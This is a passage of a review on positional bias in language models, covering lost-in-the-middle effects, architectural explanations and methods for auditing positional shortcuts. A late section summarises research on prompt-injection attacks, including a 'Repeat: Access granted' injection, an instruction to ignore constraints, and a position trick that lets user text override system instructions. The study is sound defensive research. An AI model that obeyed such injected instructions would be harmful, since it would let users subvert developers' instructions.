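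*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it, although its experiment did not use long documents. Jang, Kim and Lee trained two copies of a small model on identical sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", about invented countries. The first copy had already practised with other countries in five formats, such as questions and dialogues, and the second only with plain statements. Both completed the sentences almost perfectly. When given a list format that neither had practised, "– Capital of X:", the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right.

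The second copy had still stored the capitals. Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the one that the plain statement produces, and accuracy on the list format rose from 0% to 96.3%. A random state of the same size had no such effect. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, although this failure came from the format of the request rather than the fact's position in a document. Applying the same replacement to the fourth fact of a film entry would test the wrong-cue explanation more directly than restoring the text does.

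When Saito and colleagues named a person's language and asked whether it was correct, accuracy was near chance for the last language on the list. This could mean that the fact had not been stored, but the question format itself was also difficult. Llama 2 reached only 75% even for first languages, which it could recall almost perfectly.

Much larger models also store facts that they can't readily retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, none from an article's opening sentences. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without writing out any reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34%. The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about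 each fact, two of them in the reverse direction. When reasoning models could think first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

Facts from rarely visited pages were nearly as likely to be stored as those from popular pages, but much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those, compared with 99.5% and 84.6% for popular pages. This would be expected if popular facts appear in many documents, with different text before them each time. However, Calderon and colleagues did not compare early and late facts, and popular facts also appear more often, which could also explain the difference. A fairer test would compare facts that occur equally often in the training data, some always after the same text and some after varied text. It would require a model whose training data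 can be inspected.

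## Long prompts, where training data and architecture are rival explanations

If one of twenty documents in a prompt contains the answer, the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights, but may still miss it, depending on where the document is. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* that language models used information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. A graph of accuracy against position is therefore U-shaped. The left arm of the U is called *primacy* and the right arm *recency*.

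One explanation is a positional shortcut. If training documents usually put important facts at the start and end, a model could learn to rely on those positions. But the way a transformer passes information between words could also produce a U-shaped pattern, whatever documents the model was trained on.

### The effect in 2023 and 2026

Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In a second task, the models had to find the value for a given key in a long list. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), no model did equally well at every position in either task. GPT-3.5's performance fell by more than 20 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

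The pattern didn't appear in *Counting-Stars* (2024), a test in which models collect numbers scattered through a long text. Their mistakes weren't concentrated in the middle, and the researchers suspected that the effect depends on the task, the model and the length of the prompt.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeats the document test with newer models, using 500 questions per language. Each prompt had 20 documents, with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions when it answered without extended reasoning.

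| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was much shallower than GPT-3.5's. Some of the remaining gaps between the best and worst of the five positions may be noise, because even a model with no position bias would show a gap by chance. If such a model got 70% of 500 questions right and its mistakes at each position were independent, the gap would typically be almost 5 points. The questions are the same at every position, so the mistakes overlap and the chance gap is smaller, perhaps 2 points if results at different positions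 have a correlation of 0.8. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model, but it is unlikely to produce the same U in most of them.

The test may also be easier than real use, because the 19 other documents were chosen at random from the same dataset, whereas a search tool returns wrong documents that resemble the right one.

Reasoning at length before answering nearly removes the gaps between positions. The researchers examined 65 questions on which it had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. They attributed the improvement on 43 of them to the model better comparing conflicting documents or better identifying the relevant one. However, they chose these questions because the total score over all five positions had risen, so the examples explain why accuracy rose better than they explain why the gaps shrank.

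The bias takes a different form in multiple-choice tests, where models generally did best when the right answer was the first option. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the average gap in English from 8.0 to 3.5 points, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese with the same instruction.

The prompt can also increase the bias. Adding five worked examples without reasoning raised the English gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers suspect that the correct answers in those examples were unevenly distributed across the option letters. If so, the models picked up a positional pattern from the five examples rather than from training.

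### How a transformer can favour the ends

Language models that write from left to right use *causal masking*, so each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives early words an advantage that grows with the number of layers.

Take a prompt of three words, and suppose that each word divides its attention equally among the words it can see. The model predicts the next word from its state at the third word. After one layer, that state draws equally on all three words. In the second layer, the third word attends to the second word again, but half of the second word's state now comes from the first. The first word's total share is

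⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 61%

Each added layer gives the first word more routes to influence the last position. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network made only of attention layers, the first word's share of that influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

Trained language models don't behave like this, partly because their layers have *residual connections*. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the last word keeps some of its own information at each step. The table continues the example, and its first column shows the residual connection's share of each step.

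| Share kept by the residual connection | Layers | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| None | 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| None | 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 2 | 55.5% | 28.5% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% |

The last row forms a U-shaped curve, although the network is untrained. The row above it combines the same two effects but doesn't form a U. So the architecture can produce the curve, but whether it does depends on how strong the two effects are.

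More general theories reach the same conclusion. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that causal masking shifts influence towards early words and that stronger residual connections shift it towards recent ones, but it explicitly does not claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped curve. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) finds that neither mechanism forces a U by itself and derives extra conditions under which one appears.

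Position encodings, which tell the network where each word is, can strengthen recency. One kind subtracts a penalty of m from the attention score for every word of distance. In a single layer, the nearest words then get the most attention. Over several layers, the penalty competes with the growing number of routes from earlier words, and Wu and colleagues estimate that influence is greatest at a distance of

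x\* = t ÷ (eᵐ − 1)

where t is the number of layers. With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, the most influential word is about 8 words back in a network of 10 layers and 16 words back in one of 20. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, favours nearby words much more weakly. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wang, Zhang and others, *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, which observed that both causal masking and rotary encoding make language models depend on position.

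### Measurements before training

If the architecture causes the U, some trace of it should exist before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly a small change in each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final state of a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and very high at the last token. Untrained GPT-2 networks showed the same pattern, and removing Qwen2's rotary encoding hardly changed the pattern in Qwen2.

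The measurements closely match a formula in which words initially divide their attention about equally, as in the three-word example. Without residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through a long prompt is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ ÷ (H − 1)!

where H is the number of layers. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through has 6.6 times the influence of a token halfway through. With three layers, it has 44 times the influence.

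This is good evidence that uneven influence doesn't require training data, but influence isn't the same as retrieval accuracy. An untrained network can't answer questions, so it can't be tested for worse retrieval from the middle of a prompt. In the trained version of this small Qwen2 model, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, yet most current models' accuracy differs by only a few points between their best and worst positions. A model can apparently retrieve a fact well even if small changes to the fact's wording have little effect on the final state. Chowdhury doesn't claim that his measure predicts retrieval accuracy.

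The right arm is also much narrower than the one in the document tests. In the formula with residual connections, the recency effect before training is a spike at the last token, which isn't part of the last document when the question follows the documents. Chowdhury found that training spread the spike back over the final 10% to 15% of the prompt. So the wide right arm that could help a model answer from its last document seems to be at least partly learned.

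Training also made the middle relatively weaker, raising the ratio of highest to lowest influence from about 100 to 1,000. Chowdhury interprets this as the architecture's effect persisting, because the training signal for using a middle token is weak when that token has little influence. But one would also expect a tenfold increase if ordinary text rewards attention to the start and end. Another difficulty for his explanation is that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a model that learns to find a relevant sentence near the start may be able to find it in the middle without learning the skill again.

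Studies of trained models can't settle whether training data or architecture is responsible. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted the influence curves of pretrained models in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and actual curves was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for earlier theory. But their predictions use attention patterns and residual strengths taken from the trained networks, and training may have shaped both.

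*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to the predictions of four trained models. Shuffling the words barely changed the pattern (the correlation was above 0.99), so the models favoured certain positions even when the text wasn't meaningful. They could still have learned those preferences from their training text.

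### Changing the position of the answer in training

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of data and architecture, using very small networks. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. The researchers controlled where the matching item appeared during training.

The researchers first trained the networks on data in which the item appeared equally often at all eight positions. To test for a remaining preference, they put the same item at two positions and counted only one of the two labels as correct, then swapped the positions. The networks preferred earlier positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly, so balanced data had not removed the architecture's bias. The test is sensitive because the network can only use position to choose between identical items. But a network that breaks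 ties in favour of the start may still find a unique item at any position.

Next, they trained two-layer networks on skewed data. Networks with position encodings learned to prefer the position where the matching item had appeared in training, whether first, middle or last. When the matching item had been first in half of the training inputs and last in the other half, the networks developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. Neither balanced data nor a skew towards a single position produced this curve.

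The architecture limited what the networks could learn from the skew. With causal masking but no position encoding, a network trained on data skewed toward both ends became biased only toward the start, because masking already biased it that way.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained larger models from scratch: two versions of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They borrowed tasks from research on human memory, which has found that people also remember the start and end of a list best. The models were given lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, they had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, they had to repeat only the last one to seven words, so words near the end were needed more often.

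Models trained to recall whole lists did so almost perfectly but tended to begin with the first word. Models trained to recall the last few words showed recency. Training GPT-2 on both tasks made its recall of the whole list U-shaped. With the same training, Llama still recalled nearly everything but began from either end of the list.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U is an adaptation to what the training tasks require. Their results support this well for the right arm, because the second task requires the last words more often. The left arm is harder to explain from the training data, because no task gave extra weight to the start of the list, and the researchers shuffled the target answers so that training would not reward copying the list's order.

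They therefore looked for a cause in the architecture. A recurrent network, which also processes words in sequence, favoured the start. T5, a transformer whose encoder can attend in both directions, did not favour the start. The models differ in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that left-to-right processing contributes to primacy.

Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted layers with strong *attention sinks*, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. This removed the U-shaped curve from GPT-2's recall and had no significant effect on the task that required only the last few words. But it impaired whole-list recall well beyond the first words, so the sinks seem to help with the entire list. Both training demands and architecture therefore appear to matter in the combined condition.

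A second experiment was closer to ordinary language modelling. The models saw a list of symbols and then part of it again, and had to fill in what came next. Accuracy was close to its maximum both when the missing part came from anywhere in the list and when it usually came from near the end. A U appeared only when the two tasks were combined, and Llama's was again much smaller. So a skew in the training data doesn't always produce a visible bias, at least when the task is easy for the model.

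More training on long texts can also reduce a model's weakness with facts in the middle of a prompt. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks the model Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on such texts. At first, in prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer a particularly low probability when the relevant sentence was 30% to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably with further training. The improvement could come from practice with facts in the middle, or from getting better at long texts in general. Training two copies of a model on equally long texts, one with relevant facts mostly near the start or end and the other with them spread evenly, would help distinguish these explanations.

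### Predictions of the two accounts

Neither group of researchers defends an extreme position, but extreme versions of the two accounts make it easier to see what the experiments tested.

| Condition | If only architecture mattered | If only data mattered | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Uneven influence | No systematic preference | U-shaped influence (Chowdhury) |
| Balanced training | The preference remains | No preference | Early preference but no U in small networks (Wu and colleagues) |
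| Answers moved from the start to the end | The curve stays the same | The curve reverses | It reverses in small networks with position encodings (Wu and colleagues) |

The first two rows are evidence against a purely data-based explanation, and the last is evidence against a purely architectural one. The retrieval experiments in an earlier section give further evidence on the reversed condition, since search models also came to favour the position their training data emphasised. But those models don't write answers, and Chowdhury describes the effect of training aimed at particular positions as an open question for language models.

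The results fit an explanation that combines the two: the architecture makes some positions easier to use, and training can strengthen, weaken or reverse that tendency. This explanation is plausible, but it supports few firm predictions until someone measures how much balanced data it takes to outweigh the architecture's effect in a large model.

A U-shaped curve therefore isn't enough to show that a model has learned an artefact of its dataset. The three-word example has one without any data, and GPT-2 developed one after training on a balanced task together with a task about recent words. The second task reflects a real feature of language, since the next word in a sentence often depends mainly on the last few, so a model that gives recent words extra weight may be using position correctly.

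It is also unclear whether ordinary text has the skew that produced a U-shaped pattern in the small networks. Wu and colleagues suggest that writers may put important information at the start and end because human readers focus on those places, but they leave the question open.

Accuracy curves don't distinguish between two kinds of failure. When the answer is in the tenth of twenty documents, one model may report that it can't find the answer, while another confidently gives a wrong answer from the first document. Both count equally as errors. Only the second resembles the crime-series model that kept naming a culprit, and even that error may have occurred because the first document contained a plausible wrong answer, rather than because it came first.

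## How to test a dataset and a model for a positional shortcut

An accuracy score alone is not enough to identify a positional shortcut. The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding. Counting positions requires only the dataset, moving or deleting text requires a working model and careful editing, and retraining requires a budget for new training runs.

These tests all use the same invented example. Suppose a website uses a model to hide the part of each detective story that gives away the culprit. The model reads a whole story, divided into fifths, and picks the fifth that contains the reveal or answers that there is none. Of the 1,000 stories in the test set, 800 reveal the culprit in the last fifth and 50 do so in each of the other four. The model is right on 90% of the reveals in the last fifth and 30% of those in each earlier fifth.

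### Counting positions

The auditor first records where the relevant fact is in each document, both as a count from the start and as a share of the document's length, and plots the results. The auditor then fits a position-only baseline on some of the documents and scores it on the rest. For the invented stories, the best baseline always picks the last fifth. It is right 80% of the time, while the model, which has the whole text, is right 78%.

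A strong baseline shows that the dataset has a positional regularity, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The summariser trained on shuffled articles illustrated this. Here the model gets 60 stories right that the baseline gets wrong, and 80 wrong that the baseline gets right, so the model isn't simply applying the same rule.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, ran this kind of check on tests of AI judges. A judge is given the step-by-step log of an AI agent that failed at a task and has to find the step that caused the failure. In one benchmark, Who&When Pro, the designers made agents fail by injecting an error at one step. Xu and Gao tried a rule that always picks the last step or always picks the one before it, depending on which works better on other logs from the same agent system. This rule picked the faulty step in 51.4% of 6,257 logs, and in 78.8% of the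 logs from one system.

They also recommend counting both the errors that only the model finds and the errors that only such a rule finds. On 168 logs from an agent that analyses videos, always picking the last step was right 73% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 66% of the time. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, which suggests some real skill, but it missed 39 that the rule found, so reporting only the 27 would overstate its performance.

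### What a weak baseline can miss

On logs from another system, ALFAgent, the same rule was right in only 2 of 311 cases. But in 310 of the 311 logs, the injected error was in the last step that contained any written reasoning. Picking that step therefore found 99.7% of the errors without using what the text said. The errors had no regular position in the log as a whole, so an auditor who tested only the first rule would have missed this shortcut.

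In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) use an artificial dataset to show that a dataset can contain a shortcut even when a model that sees only part of each example fails. Each example has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the pair identifies the right answer but neither word does so alone. A model that sees only one sentence can't do better than chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% by using the code words, without understanding either sentence.

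The same thing can happen with position. Suppose half of a collection comes from a magazine that always reveals the culprit in the first fifth of a story, and the other half from one that always does so in the last fifth. A predictor that uses only the position of each fifth can't determine which of the two contains the reveal, but one that also uses the magazine is right every time.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI, a real dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require both sentences. In one of these, the added noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". The classifier correctly labeled the pair a contradiction, probably because training examples had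 paired children smiling at a camera with children crying.

A baseline's low score rules out only the regularities that baseline can use. An auditor should therefore try several baselines, measuring position from the start, from the end, as a proportion of the document's length, and relative to landmarks such as headings or words from the question. Combining position with the document's type or source is also worthwhile.

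### Scoring each position separately

If a share wₖ of the test documents has the fact in position band k, and the model's accuracy there is aₖ, the ordinary score is

headline score = Σ wₖ aₖ

The *position-balanced score* gives each of the K bands equal weight instead:

balanced score = (1/K) Σ aₖ

For the website's model, the headline score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, and the balanced score is (90% + 4 × 30%) ÷ 5 = 42%. The position-only baseline has a headline score of 80% and a balanced score of 20%, so the model beats it only on the balanced score.

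The balanced score depends on how the auditor divides the documents. With two bands, the last fifth and everything before it, the same model would score 60%. The balanced score is also less precise than the headline score, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points rather than under 3, because each of the earlier fifths has only 50 stories. An auditor should choose the bands before looking at the results and publish the accuracy in each one.

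The gap between 78% and 42% shows that the headline score is a poor guide for someone whose stories reveal the culprit early. It doesn't prove that the model has taken a positional shortcut, because the early reveals may be harder to recognise. In a conventional whodunit, the detective names the killer in front of everyone. A story that reveals the killer in chapter two may do so through a stained glove or an unguarded thought, and a model that ignored position might still miss most of these clues.

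The wrong answers give a little more information without another test. Suppose the model gets 140 of the 200 early reveals wrong and picks the last fifth in 120 of those cases. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong fifths, it would pick the last one 35 times. The excess fits a positional shortcut, but endings also tend to discuss the culprit, so a model that relies on content alone may pick them too.

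### Moving the fact

The *moving test* tests the model rather than the dataset. It puts the same fact at different places in a document, leaves the rest unchanged and compares the model's outputs. Such edited inputs are called *counterfactuals*. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes Srikanth and Rudinger's proposal to use them to test whether a model given the full input relies on a cue that a partial-input baseline has revealed.

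For the website's model, the auditor could take 200 stories with late reveals and move each reveal to an earlier fifth, then move the reveals of the 200 other stories to the last fifth. Moving a passage may confuse the model wherever it ends up, so the comparison should use a sham move, in which the reveal moves by a few paragraphs but stays in the same fifth. The results in the table are invented.

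| Stories | Accuracy with the reveal in the last fifth | Accuracy with the reveal in an earlier fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Originally late reveals | 86% (sham move) | 50% |
| Originally early reveals | 58% | 28% (sham move) |

Moving a reveal changes accuracy by 36 points for one group and 30 for the other, an average of 33. If the early reveals were merely harder, the two figures in each row would be equal. With position held constant, the groups differ by 28 and 22 points, an average of 25, whereas the two figures in each column would be equal if only position mattered. So a little over half of the 58-point gap between the sham moves comes from position, and the rest comes from the stories themselves.

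The rise from 28% to 58% is better evidence than the fall from 86% to 50%, because bad editing can easily lower accuracy but is unlikely to double it.

The main weakness of this test is still that moving a passage can make the text incoherent. If the detective names the gardener in chapter two and then spends ten chapters wondering who did it, the story no longer makes sense, and a careful reader might reasonably doubt that the early passage was the reveal. Sham moves don't create this contradiction. The problem is smaller for collections of short independent items, such as search results, because their order matters little.

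The order of the surrounding text can also change the result. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, the main version of the moving test also reversed the order of the two thirds of the document around the evidence, to make every version about equally disjointed. With this reversal, position explained 77% of the variation in average scores on web documents for a Qwen3 search model trained on early answers, compared with 41% when the other two thirds stayed in their natural order. The order made little difference for ModernBERT. Running the test both ways shows whether a result depends on the order of the surrounding text.

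### Moving a cue instead of the fact

If moving the fact would ruin the document, a tester may be able to move the suspected cue instead. Xu and Gao left the faulty step in place in the ALFAgent logs and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible sentences about the task. The reasoning then continued to step 30, the last step of every log, so the point where it ended no longer marked the error.

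With the added sentences, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which had special training for the task. The other judges were small Qwen models fine-tuned on labelled ALFAgent logs. They scored at least 99.7% on the original logs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, but with the added sentences, the two copies of the smaller model lost 98 and 99 points, and the two copies of the larger one lost 31 and 36.

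Most of the fine-tuned judges' losses must come from the cue they had learned, not from some other confusion caused by the added sentences. On the same logs, the larger Qwen model lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and a simple classifier that judged each step separately, and so couldn't tell where the reasoning stopped, lost 9.0.

An auditor should measure both how much accuracy a model loses when the cue moves and where its answers go, because a model can depend on a cue without following it precisely. When the cue moved to step 30, the fine-tuned judges moved at most 8.4% of their answers there. Most of their new wrong answers fell at other steps after the error. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed much of the judges' dependence on it.

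### Removing the fact

The *removal test* deletes the fact, or uses a document that never contained it, and checks whether the model still makes a confident prediction. The crime-series episode without a perpetrator was an accidental example. A deliberate test should also delete an unrelated passage of the same length, because any deletion may affect the model's confidence.

Suppose the auditor takes 200 stories in which the website's model correctly picks the last fifth.

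| Change to the story | Average confidence that the last fifth contains the reveal (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Delete an unrelated passage from the last fifth | 80% |
| Delete the reveal | 68% |
| Replace the whole last fifth with a quiet train journey | 57% |

Deleting the reveal lowers the model's confidence by 12 points more than deleting an unrelated passage, so the model uses the reveal. But most of its confidence remains. Some of this may be reasonable, because the closing pages could still mention an arrest or a widow's suspicion of the gardener. The train journey contains no such hints, yet the model is still 57% confident that it reveals a killer. The model seems to rely on what usually happens at that point in a detective story.

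But the model may have had too few training stories without a reveal to learn the answer "none", a possibility the crime series also left open. The auditor should therefore repeat the deletion on the early-reveal stories and check which fifth the model picks. Favouring the last fifth would suggest a positional shortcut, because avoiding the answer "none" would not by itself lead the model to that fifth.

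### Checking confidence at each position

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The website's model could look perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly calibrated at some positions, as in these invented figures.

| Fifth that the model picked | Stories | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
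|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 840 | 79% | 86% |
| Any earlier one | 160 | 73% | 38% |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 78% |

A user who sees that the model is 73% sure of an early reveal would trust it almost twice as much as it deserves.

The table groups stories by the fifth that the model picked. Grouping them by the true position of the reveal can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because the model isn't given that position and can't adjust its confidence to it. For example, the position-only baseline always picks the last fifth, and if it always states 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on this test set. Grouped by true position, the same answers would look underconfident on late reveals, where they are always right, and extremely overconfident on early ones, where they are always wrong.

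This example also shows that a model can be well calibrated and still rely on a shortcut, since the baseline uses only position. Nor is poor calibration proof of a shortcut. Calibration measures whether users can trust the stated confidence, so it is mainly useful for estimating the harm a shortcut does once other tests have shown that position matters.

### Adding neutral text

Moving the key fact can show that position matters, but not whether the model relies on the fact's distance from the start, its distance from the end or its relative position in the text. Adding neutral text can help separate these possibilities. For example, a tester could add descriptions of scenery and weather at various places in a 200-sentence story that reveals the culprit in sentence 180.

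| Version | Sentence number of the reveal | Share of the way through | Sentences after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% | 20 |
| 50 sentences added at the start | 230 | 92% | 20 |
| 50 sentences added at the end | 180 | 72% | 70 |
| 45 added at the start, 5 at the end | 225 | 90% | 25 |

The three longer versions have the same length and the same added sentences, so length alone can't explain a difference between them. If the model still finds the reveal when the sentences are added at the start but often misses it when they are added at the end, it isn't relying on the sentence number. It may be relying on the share of the story that comes before the reveal or on the reveal's distance from the end. The last row can help separate these two, but it changes the distance by only five sentences. A longer story would allow a bigger difference. Cutting neutral text works the same way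 in reverse.

The added text may not be neutral. Fifty sentences of scenery after the reveal look like an epilogue, and the model may respond to that instead of to the reveal's changed position. Long additions can also make the task harder regardless of position. It helps to try several kinds of filler, including meaningless text.

### Reading position inside the model

All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone with access to the model's internal states can also train a probe, like those used on the invented biographies, to predict a word's position from those states. A successful probe is weak evidence of a positional shortcut, for two reasons.

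The probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* that gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the labels.

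A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores *selectivity*. The probes were nearly equally accurate on the real task, but the linear one had a selectivity of 26.0 points against 4.5, so its accuracy is better evidence about ELMo and depends less on the probe's ability to memorise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has used the intended information.

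*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control task because "love" is always a noun or always a verb in it, whereas in real English the word can be either. The best model for the control task only memorises, so the comparison may be unfair.

A probe can also take a positional shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from one run of a model into another, will lead to a right answer. States from early in the model's written reasoning led to right answers more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, so position alone did not explain their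 performance. Any study that probes for a property that tends to appear at particular positions could use this check.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, which is expected when position is part of the model's input. To test whether the model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases it from the internal states and checks how the model's predictions change. The study found that a probe can easily read a property that the model doesn't use for its main task.

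Erasing position information from a model's internal states can remove more than a shortcut, because the model also needs word order to work out who killed whom. If accuracy collapses afterwards, the model may simply be unable to parse the sentences. A narrower effect is better evidence of a shortcut, such as a smaller gap between late and early reveals with no change in accuracy on short, simple sentences. Erasing an equally large but unrelated part of the internal states would show how much damage the procedure itself causes.

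### Changing position numbers in a chat model

Changing the position numbers a model receives is more precise than erasing them. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed these numbers to find a positional shortcut and then to reduce it.

A chat model receives the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and the user's message as one continuous text, with markers between them. In these experiments, the model should obey the system prompt and treat the user's message only as data. For example, if the system prompt asks it to extract verbs and the user writes "Repeat: Access granted", it should extract the verbs. If the model confuses the two roles, users can override the developer's instructions.

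Wang and colleagues suspected that some training against such attacks teaches models to recognise suspicious phrases instead of roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with one such method, then told it to ignore its constraints. The model refused 99.8% of requests when this instruction came from the user and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, where the model should have obeyed it. Before the fine-tuning, it refused 100% when the instruction came from the user and 74% when it was in the system prompt.

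They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and tested it on attacks, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising what attacks look like. At first the model identified instructions partly by the type of task, so it tended to obey requests such as checking grammar even when they came from the user. Adding examples with the two roles' contents swapped raised its resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 72%.

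The improved model still failed when the system prompt began with a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. In one test, adding the first of these sentences lowered its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy fell much less when the same sentences came after the main instruction. This suggested that the model treated only the text nearest the start as privileged, but the meaning of the added sentences might also have caused the drop.

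Wang and colleagues therefore tried two changes that added no meaning. They inserted blank filler before the main instruction, and separately, they left the text alone and raised the instruction's position numbers, as if it came later. In both cases, the model became less likely to treat the instruction as an instruction the further its position was from the start. Each change has a weakness, since blank filler looks odd and a jump in the numbering is unfamiliar to the model. Because the weaknesses differ but the results agree, a positional shortcut is the most likely explanation.

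To reduce it, they changed the numbering during training. If the last token of the system prompt has position k, the first token of the user's message normally has position k + 1. They gave it position

k + 1 + d

with a fixed gap d of 256 or 512, and kept the order within each part unchanged. With d = 512, a user's message that follows token 8 begins at 521 instead of 9. Models trained this way resisted attacks better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones when general sentences came first, and this held for both Llama and Gemma, a model family from Google. Adding examples with such sentences to the training data also helped.

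The effect varied across sets of attacks. When Wang and colleagues applied the gap to the original training data, without the swapped examples, the share of attacks that Llama resisted rose from 33% to 62% on one set and from 33% to 37% on another, but fell from 90% to 85% on a third. Accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed about the same, at 96% to 97% compared with 98%.

This method still lets the model use position but gives it a more reliable cue, because the developer's software can insert the gap whatever the prompt contains. Closeness to the start stops working as a cue as soon as someone puts a greeting before the instruction.

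### Retraining on a changed distribution

Tests on a finished model can't show whether its preference came from the training data or the architecture. Retraining can test whether the data is responsible, as it did for the search models.

Suppose the website trained its model on 10,000 stories with the same mix as the test set, so the reveal falls in the first fifth of 500 stories, the second fifth of another 500, and so on through the fourth fifth. A balanced training set can have 500 stories for each fifth, or 2,500 in all. The auditor also needs a copy trained on 2,500 stories with the original mix, to separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data. These numbers are invented too.

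| Training set of 2,500 stories | Late reveals | Earlier reveals | Headline score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 88% | 28% | 76% | 40% |
| Balanced | 75% | 54% | 71% | 58% |

The gap between late and early reveals falls from 60 points to 21, so the training distribution caused most of it. The remaining 21 points are close to the 25 attributed to the stories themselves in the moving test. The skewed version's ordinary score is 5 points higher, and the search models also showed an advantage for the skewed version.

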